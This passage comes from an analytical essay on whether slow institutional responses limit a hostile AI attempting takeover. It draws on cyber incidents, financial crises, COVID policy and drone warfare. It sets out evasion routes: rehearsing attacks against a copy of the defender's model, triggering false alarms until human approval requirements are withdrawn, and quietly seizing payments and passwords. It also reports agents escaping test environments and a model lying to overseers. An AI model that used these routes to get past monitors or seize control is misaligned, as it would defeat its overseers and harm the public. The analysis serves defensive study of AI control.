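In the earlier example, a slow defender broke any given tactic once every 200 days on average. The table compares that defender with one who uses AI and breaks tactics ten times as fast.

| Tactics still working | Broken every 200 days | Broken every 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of a 12-hour attack with fresh tactics | 99.75% | 97.5% |
| 90 days after the agent learned them | 64% | 1.1% |
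| 300 days after the agent learned them | 22% | 1 in 3 million |

Even the fast defender hardly changes the defenses the agent faces during a short attack. The improvement comes almost entirely from the agent's tactics becoming outdated before the attack begins. The defender would therefore seriously hinder an agent that learned its tactics a year ago but have little effect on one that learned them the same day.

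Uneven adoption would undo much of this benefit. Suppose 80 of 100 organisations became ten times as fast and the other 20 stayed as they were. If each organisation changed independently, a 300-day-old tactic would still work against at least one of them about 99% of the time, so an attacker who needed only one would hardly be worse off. An attacker who needed all 100 would have no realistic chance, but it had almost none before.

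Attackers can also use AI to find new tactics. An intruder can search for flaws with the same models defenders use, and doesn't have to wait for a maintainer to write a patch or a hospital to install it. Anthropic's early-access programme gives defenders a head start, but this helps much only if they use it to fix flaws. Once attackers get a similar model, they can find and exploit any flaw still in the backlog.

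A patched flaw is also only mildly novel, because an intruder can usually see that its tactic has failed and try another. Defenders could create more serious novelty by making the network misleading. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that a company might keep false documents on its servers to reduce the harm from theft. AI could create different false documents, fake accounts and decoy machines for every company, and replace them each night. An intruder could not learn these in advance, and some would alert the defenders to its presence. A good supply of old tactics would not be enough, because the intruder would have to judge whether what it found made sense.

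The contest gives some reason to think that AI defences could vary in other ways. The winning team used eight patching agents with different designs, expecting each to succeed in different cases. Zhang and colleagues found that the seven teams' systems also differed widely in design. But systems with different designs may still depend on the same underlying models.

### Many defenders running the same model

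Only a few companies make the most capable AI models. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) expects most financial institutions and authorities to end up using the same few models. He names the Bank of Korea, which uses a domestic model, as the only exception among the authorities. He and Uthemann worry mainly about banks making the same mistakes at the same time. Defenders that all use the same models would create a similar problem in computer security.

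Buying the same monitoring system five times adds much less protection than it seems to. An intruder who must get past five systems that each miss one intrusion in ten will succeed once in 100,000 attempts if the systems' mistakes are independent. If all five run the same model and miss exactly the same things, the intruder will succeed once in ten attempts. Real systems would fall between these extremes, since each sees different data and has different instructions.

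An attacker can also practise against a shared model. It could test thousands of simulated break-ins on a copy of the defender's model and save the ones the copy misses for the real attack. In the proof by Richens and colleagues, the outsider learned how often a door stuck by watching which options the robot chose. An attacker could learn a defender's habits in much the same way, without any general ability to predict what people would do. Danielsson and Uthemann want supervisors to put questions to banks' AI systems, and the same questions would be just as useful to an attacker who could put them to a supervisor's AI system.

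A hostile AI built on the same model as the defender's AI could often predict roughly what the defender would do by asking itself what it would do in the defender's place, without needing a copy of the defending AI. This could make the defender's responses much less novel to the hostile AI. Slow human institutions don't have this problem, because an attacker can't repeatedly test copies of their officials before an attack.

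A copy of the defender's AI would not make the defender fully predictable. The attacker would still have to guess the defender's private data, instructions and tools, and language models often give different answers to the same question. The defender could also randomise its choices, as the poker program Pluribus did with its bets, so that even a perfect copy would reveal only the probability of each choice. Officials who occasionally overrule the AI would also make the defender harder to predict, but would slow it down.

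Sharing a model can shorten the last stage of response lag. If the developer learns of a trick that the model misses, one update can protect everyone who uses it, with much less delay than hospitals have in installing patches. But an update also gives whoever controls it a way into every customer's defences, as the SolarWinds intruders showed with Orion.

### Letting a defending AI act

Defenders have some reason to distrust the AI they would rely on. OpenAI and Anthropic supply models to defenders, and agents from both have broken into other organisations. TechRadar reports that Google and Meta have each disclosed one case of an agent escaping a test environment. An AI with permission to change every machine on a network could do a lot of harm by misunderstanding its task, though these incidents do not show that a defending AI would turn against its owner.

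An AI that defenders rely on might also lie to them. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model, instructed to make a profit and obey securities laws, traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. Supervisors who asked such a system what it would do in a crisis could not simply trust the answer. OpenAI has a version of this problem when it uses its own models to check what its agents did. A model that overlooks a certain kind of misconduct when acting may also overlook it when checking, though there is no sign that the models have hidden anything.

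Checking with another company's model would help, if one is available. In September 2026, Donald Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with the UK's testers until American testers had tested them. The UK government says it has since worked with the White House to keep its access. A similar request could interrupt access for a government that relied on those models to defend its networks.

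Requiring a person to approve every action would limit the damage from a bad decision. Bernardi and colleagues list this among the defences against people losing control to AI decision-makers, and list AI-enhanced cyber defence as protection against attacks on critical infrastructure. The two measures can conflict. Danielsson and Uthemann think that human experts can't effectively oversee AI working at machine speed, and that waiting for their approval might make a financial crisis worse.

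False alarms are the best practical argument for requiring a person to approve the AI's actions. Suppose a hospital's AI checks 100,000 logins a day and wrongly blocks one in 10,000. It will lock out ten staff members a day, or 3,650 a year, some of them during emergencies. If the hospital has one real intrusion a year, nearly all the blocks will be mistakes. The hospital will soon tell the AI to ask before blocking anyone, and an intruder who arrives at four in the morning will again be free to act until somebody reads the AI's message.

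One compromise is to let the defending AI take small, easily reversed steps on its own, such as disconnecting one machine for an hour while it wakes somebody up, but require approval for larger ones, such as shutting down a ward's equipment. This would have helped against an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal, whose break-in probably took about an hour. It would help less if the hostile AI deliberately caused false alarms until the staff withdrew the permission.

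Someone must also answer for what the AI does. World Commerce Review's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* lists six questions that Danielsson and Uthemann would ask before letting AI do a regulator's job, including whether people can assign responsibility for its mistakes, whether the authority makes decisions on its own, and whether a mistake would be catastrophic. In March 2023, an AI could have drafted the plan to protect bank deposits within minutes, but the Treasury Secretary and the other officials would still have had to approve it unless Congress had passed a law letting the AI act without them.

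A hospital can authorise an AI to act on its own network without asking anyone. It cannot authorise that AI to repair its supplier's software or to disconnect another hospital that is spreading the attack. It would depend on other organisations to do those things, and some of them may not read its message until the next afternoon.

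## What the cases share and where they differ

Defenders lost time at every stage of response lag, and the slowest stage varied considerably between cases. The last column of the table gives a judgement on whether someone who had studied the defenders beforehand would have recognised what they eventually did.

| Case | Longest stage of delay | Length of that delay | Did the opponent plan? | Eventual response |
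|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the UK, early 2020 | Deciding | 66 days | No | New to the UK, though other countries had tried it |
| Sterling, 1992 | None stands out | Hours | Yes | Familiar |
| The Fed, 2007–08 | Attributing | About 13 months | No | New |
| The Fed, March 2020 | None stands out | Days | No | Familiar at first, partly new within eight days |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Deciding | More than seven months | No | Part familiar, part new |
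| Listed software flaws, 2025 | Acting and spreading the fix | Median of 43 days for a full fix, but far longer for many machines | Yes | Familiar |
| SolarWinds, 2019–20 | Noticing | About eight months, then six more to attribute | Yes | Familiar |
| Salt Typhoon | Noticing and attributing | About three years | Yes | Mostly familiar |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Noticing and attributing | Nine days | Agents coordinated the attack but showed no sign of preparing for the response | Familiar |
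| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Noticing | 54 days | The agent worked around obstacles but showed no sign of preparing for a response | Familiar repairs, with a new law planned |

When opponents hid, defenders lost time mostly in noticing the threat or working out who was behind it. When the danger was visible, they usually lost time deciding what to do about it, although the Fed took over a year to understand a crisis that was front-page news.

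The clearest new responses, the UK lockdown and the Fed's measures of late 2008, came in crises that nobody had planned, while defenders responded to spies and AI agents mostly with ordinary repairs. This difference doesn't show that people are less inventive against opponents who plan, because a spy in a telephone network doesn't cause mass illness, and defenders had less reason to try anything drastic. The cases also weren't chosen at random, so counting them can't show how often slow defenders do something new.

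### Long waits followed by large jumps

An institution that seldom changes may change a great deal when it does. In 1993, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed a theory of this, called *punctuated equilibrium* after an idea in evolutionary biology. As *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (2014) explains it, political and social forces hold a policy in place for long periods, until something disrupts them and a surge of changes quickly produces a new equilibrium. If the theory is right, a hostile AI could face almost no change for years and then more than it can handle.

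*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) gives the example of Social Security, the US public pension system. After amending it substantially in 1939, Congress made only two very minor changes over the next decade, although Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both urged reform and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. In August 1950, Congress raised benefits by 77% and extended coverage to many more people. Real spending on the programme grew by 25% the next year and 37% the year after.

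Jones and his co-authors attribute the pattern to friction. It is easier to get a hearing on a bill than a vote, and easier to get a bill through one house of Congress than to make it law. In an institution without friction, the response R to a signal of strength S would be R = βS, where β measures how much the institution gains from responding. Friction subtracts an amount C, so the response becomes R = βS − C, and the institution does nothing until βS is larger than C. They compare this to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates together while pressure builds.

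Suppose a problem adds one unit of pressure every month, and unanswered pressure accumulates. An agency that acts on one unit makes a small change every month. A parliament that needs 24 units changes nothing for two years and then makes a change 24 times as large. After ten years, both have changed by 120 units.

This is a serious problem for the claim that slowness lowers novelty, because friction has bunched the changes together without reducing their total. An AI running a month-long operation has a 23 in 24 chance of encountering no change from the parliament and a 1 in 24 chance of encountering two years' worth at once.

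Budget data can show whether real institutions behave like this. The usual measure is *kurtosis*, which is high when most changes are very small and a few are enormous. It is the average fourth power of the changes' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance.

Over 100 years, one hypothetical programme's budget rises by 5% in half of the years and falls by 5% in the other half. A second programme's budget stays the same in 98 of the years, rises by about 35% in one year and falls by about 35% in another. The yearly changes in both budgets have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5%, but their kurtosis is 1 for the first budget and 50 for the second. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3.

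Jones and colleagues calculated kurtosis for several American institutions, using more than 300,000 observations in all.

| What changed | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Votes in House of Representatives elections | 3.67 |
| Share prices (Dow Jones average) | 7.63 |
| Number of presidential executive orders | 9.75 |
| Number of laws enacted | 23.81 |
| Number of House hearings | 29.28 |
| Spending that Congress authorised, by category | 85.29 |

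The order broadly fits the theory, since voters and share traders can act without anyone's agreement, while passing a budget requires many people to agree. But the figure for laws is lower than the figure for hearings, even though passing a law is harder than holding a hearing.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, found that friction increased at later stages of policymaking in Belgium and Denmark. According to *A general empirical law of public budgets*, budgets in many Western democracies change mostly by small amounts and occasionally by large ones, whether the system is parliamentary or presidential. Jones (2017) expects the large changes to be more pronounced in more federal countries, where authority is more divided.

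Researchers disagree more about how to measure the excess of very large changes than about whether it exists. Ordinary kurtosis depends so heavily on extreme values that Jones and colleagues left out changes of more than 1,000%. Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a continuing debate over which statistic to use instead. The 2014 robustness study found that the excess held up well.

But these figures measure the size of the changes, and we can infer little from them about how new the changes were. A government that doubles its cyber-defence budget may buy twice as much of the equipment it already has. The 1950 reform was very large, but anyone who had read the previous decade's bills would have known roughly what it might contain. Its date was harder to predict. An AI could likewise prepare for measures that people have repeatedly proposed but never adopted.

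Hogan, Howlett and Murphy (2022), in *Re-thinking the coronavirus pandemic as a policy punctuation*, find that COVID-19 mostly had this effect on policy. They compare the pandemic to a snowplough, which clears an existing road and lets traffic move faster. For example, the pandemic sped up the UK government's existing plan to overhaul its rail franchises. Most of the tools governments used against the pandemic also existed beforehand. Hogan and colleagues also cite Starke and colleagues, who studied four crises in four welfare states and found no fundamental change in policy. Starke's group suggested that in an emergency "humans tend to stick to what they know best".

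That evidence is also limited, because Hogan and colleagues wrote after only two years of the pandemic and were mainly interested in lasting changes to policy. A lockdown of a few months may not change a country's long-term policies, but it would matter a great deal to an opponent that had to operate during it.

Governments may also be less sluggish in an emergency than the theory implies. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) base the theory on *disproportionate information processing*, in which decision-makers respond too little to most signals and too much to a few. Once something has their attention, the delay can end quickly. Executive orders, which a president can issue alone, also have much lower kurtosis than laws. This is only weak evidence, since the data count orders regardless of what they do, but many emergency measures come from executives rather than parliaments.

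An attack can also set off a jump, if Sammy Martin is right about how people react once they fear death. Jumps are therefore a greater danger to a long or conspicuous operation than to a short or quiet one. Still, an AI that had studied earlier proposals would find some jumps less surprising than they looked.

### Variety among defenders

Several bodies that fail to agree may do several different things. In Latin America, COVID-19 restrictions varied a lot between states in Brazil and Mexico but were much more uniform in Bolivia and Chile, which followed central policies. Knowing how one state or region behaved would have helped an opponent predict the next one less in Brazil than in Chile. On this view, slow institutions present an opponent with less that is new, but poor coordination partly makes up for this.

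Computer security researchers have argued about software variety for over twenty years. In 2003 Dan Geer and several colleagues warned that so many computers ran Microsoft's software that one flaw could expose most of them at once. They called this a monoculture, after a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

Uncoordinated organisations can still form a monoculture. According to *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security*, firms tend to choose widely used software because it brings economies of scale. A thousand hospitals that never speak to one another can therefore all buy the same product, which leaves them with the same flaws and no joint plan for fixing them.

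Buying different products has limited benefit because they can contain the same vulnerabilities. Published flaws in 11 operating systems over 18 years suggest that some combinations have few flaws in common, so choosing carefully helps. But *The Attack of the Clones* describes programs that share code, and computers with several copies of the same program. Someone who updates one copy may believe the job is finished while another stays vulnerable.

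Governments can converge without a central authority too, as they did when they copied one another's COVID-19 restrictions. An earlier version of the study by Sebhatu and colleagues, *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of Covid-19 policies*, reports that infections, deaths and intensive-care capacity predicted the measures only weakly. An observer could therefore have predicted a country's next measure fairly well from what its neighbours were doing, with little knowledge of its epidemic.

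Another problem with treating variety as novelty is that an AI may be able to prepare for variety in advance. If 100 organisations use ten different security products, an AI could practise against all ten before it begins, and would then only have to recognise which product each target uses. This would require a larger repertoire rather than a world model, and the larger repertoire would be necessary only if the AI needed to compromise more than one of the organisations.

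Variety is more useful to defenders when the attacker cannot learn it in advance. Many old attacks relied on knowing where a program kept its data in memory. Software makers responded by placing the data at random, which eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* describes as a way to create diversity within a single operating system. If the data is equally likely to be in any of 65,536 places, a memorised address works about once in that many attempts, and a wrong guess often crashes the program, which somebody may notice. Attackers eventually found ways to make programs reveal the addresses, so randomisation made these attacks harder but did not stop them.

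Operating system makers designed this variety centrally and sent it to every customer, so the most useful kind of variety came from unusually well-coordinated defenders. Organisations that fail to coordinate end up with whatever variety has built up over time, including some neglected machines that are easier to attack than anything a designer would have chosen.

### Against an enemy people can see

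Institutions faced no deliberate opponent in the bank runs of 2008 or the pandemic of 2020. People might respond to a hostile AI more as they would to an invading army, in which case the slow committees of those years would be a poor guide. Those defending sterling did face opponents who planned, but those opponents wanted money and threatened nobody's life.

The war between Russia and Ukraine is a much closer comparison. Both armies rely heavily on drones, which the Council on Foreign Relations says have caused 75–85% of casualties in the most dangerous zone along the front. The Kyiv Independent describes a continuous loop in which one side builds a new drone, the other finds a countermeasure, and the first side alters the drone to get past it.

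CEPA, a think tank, reports two estimates of how long this takes. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the research organisation CNA, concluded that the two sides were developing new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months. David Kirichenko, a war correspondent, thought a few months was typical and a few weeks sometimes possible. These are close observers' judgements rather than figures from a systematic record, but they agree fairly well.

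Fog gave Russian forces a temporary advantage in late 2025. According to Trench Art's *Ukraine Penetrates The Fog Of War*, Russian vehicles began advancing under fog in October because drones had trouble seeing them. In early November they used thick fog to break through around the city of Pokrovsk. The tactic worked for a few weeks before the Ukrainians adapted.

Verizon's median of 43 days to fully fix a listed software flaw falls within Bendett's range, but in about the same time Ukrainian and Russian engineers had to do much more than install somebody else's fix. They had to find out what the enemy had changed, invent a countermeasure, build it and get it to the front.

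They managed this partly by involving many more people. In 2022, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year of one type alone, the small drones that pilots fly by video feed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the Ukrainian system as distributed and bottom-up, with hundreds of firms and volunteer groups. Ukraine could not afford foreign defences against Russia's long-range attack drones, so its firms developed interceptor drones. Just Security reports that they were producing up to 1,000 of these a day by early 2026.

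The Strategist says decentralisation let Ukrainian units bypass bureaucracy early in the war but had produced "a zoo of incompatible systems" by 2025. This variety probably gives Russian engineers more designs to counter, but it also means Ukrainian soldiers have to find more kinds of spare parts.

Of the cases here, the drone war in Ukraine is the best evidence for the original argument against takeover. Both sides knew they had an enemy, and both kept producing new situations for years. An AI that had memorised the drone tactics of 2023 would have been unprepared for the drones that Russia later guided through long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot stop. Expecting the other side to try new radio frequencies would not have helped.

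Still, even front-line adaptation is slow compared with a computer attack. Under the earlier model, in which the average number of changes is rT, a 12-hour operation would have a 0.6% to 3.6% chance of facing a change to any given tactic. A two-year operation would face an average of 8 to 52 changes. So the war suggests that people can make a long struggle very unfamiliar, but it leaves the objection to step 2 mostly intact for an attack that ends before anyone can build anything.

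The armies also had advantages that the defenders of a hospital network would lack at first. The Lowy Institute points out that both armies had gone through periods of reform before the full-scale invasion of 2022, which gave them a foundation for adapting. Soldiers could also see within hours whether a countermeasure stopped the enemy's drones, and they knew who was attacking them.

A hostile AI might take care not to look like an enemy. Salt Typhoon was a planned operation by a foreign power, as far as the US government can tell, and American carriers still took months to remove it. People seem to respond faster when they are obviously under attack and have the means to do something about it. An opponent's plan may even slow them down if it involves making the attack look like a series of ordinary faults.

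### Novelty from the AI's own actions

A sceptic could doubt that most of the unfamiliarity comes from people and argue that an AI would create plenty of it by itself. The system that played Breakout failed when its paddle was moved, even though the game had no opponent trying to beat it.

If an AI cuts off a region's electricity to stop people from coordinating, the disruption spreads without any official having to make a decision. Mobile phone masts start to fail when their batteries run down, water pressure drops in tall buildings, and shops can't take card payments. The AI may itself be running in a data centre that has switched to diesel generators, whose next fuel delivery depends on a driver nobody can reach by phone.

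An AI could prepare for each failure separately and still be unprepared for several at once. If ten systems can each be working or broken, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and only ten of them have exactly one broken system. Some of the others have occurred in past disasters, but probably not with an AI in charge of the systems that still worked.

Slow defenders don't reduce this kind of novelty, and they may increase it. If engineers restore the power within an hour, the region returns to conditions that are well covered in the AI's training data, but during a three-week outage it becomes less and less like anywhere the AI has read about. Similarly, the long delay in responding to COVID-19 left governments facing a situation so far outside their plans that they ordered people to stay at home.

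However, an AI can choose to avoid much of the disruption. It could try to gain control of payments, passwords or official decisions while ordinary services keep running, so that the world still resembles what it saw in training. This would be slower and less forceful, but it would depend less on predicting unfamiliar consequences and may attract less attention. The sceptic's reply works best against scenarios in which the AI causes great disruption early.

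Slow defenders would also give an AI time to study its new surroundings, much as agents did on AISI's Zero Energy range. A damaged power grid would be much harder to experiment on, because it keeps changing as equipment fails, an experiment can break something permanently, and the AI cannot start again from a saved copy. The AI would have to predict at least some of the consequences before acting, so it would still need a world model even if no human defender responded.

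### Less novelty and less difficulty

A slow defender is easier to beat for reasons unrelated to novelty, the simplest being that the attacker gets more attempts. Suppose attempts are independent, and each has a 1% chance of success for an agent with only a learned repertoire and a 10% chance for an agent with a good world model.

| Attempts before defenders respond | Repertoire only | World model |
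|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 300 | 95% | Almost certain |

Both agents benefit from the delay because it allows more attempts. With ten attempts, the agent with the world model gains more percentage points in its overall chance of success, and the other agent nearly catches up only after hundreds. The chance of success in each attempt stays the same, so every attempt is as unfamiliar as the first and the defenders are no more predictable.

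Lower novelty would have a different effect. Suppose the defenders still allow only one attempt, but have changed so little since the agents' training that the repertoire now succeeds 8% of the time. The agent with the world model might improve only from 10% to 11%, since it could already work out most of what the defenders would do. The repertoire would then work nearly as well as the world model, as the objection to step 2 requires.

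Old software flaws come closest to this second situation. Salt Typhoon could use flaws that Cisco had patched more than a year earlier because many owners had not installed the patches. A tactic memorised in 2023 would have worked just as well. The 1992 sterling crisis is similar, except that the Bank of England acted within hours, doing what speculators expected.

Long dwell times are more ambiguous. An intruder who goes unnoticed for 393 days can keep using old tactics, but can also study the network, correct mistakes and plan the next step. An agent with a world model would probably make better use of that time, or of the seven months that supervisors spent on one agreement with Silicon Valley Bank.

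It is risky to infer an attacker's abilities from its success. The SolarWinds intruders were skilled people who could predict a great deal about their victims. They spent fifteen months inside the company, which shows how much time such people can get. It does not show whether an agent that could only repeat what it had learned would also have reached nine federal agencies.

Testers could separate the two effects on a cyber range. They could let one security team respond at once from a published playbook, and make a second team wait a day and then respond however it liked. An agent that mainly lacks skill should do worse against the first team. An agent that depends on a fixed repertoire should cope with the playbook but fail when the second team starts to improvise, unless the agent has already finished by then.
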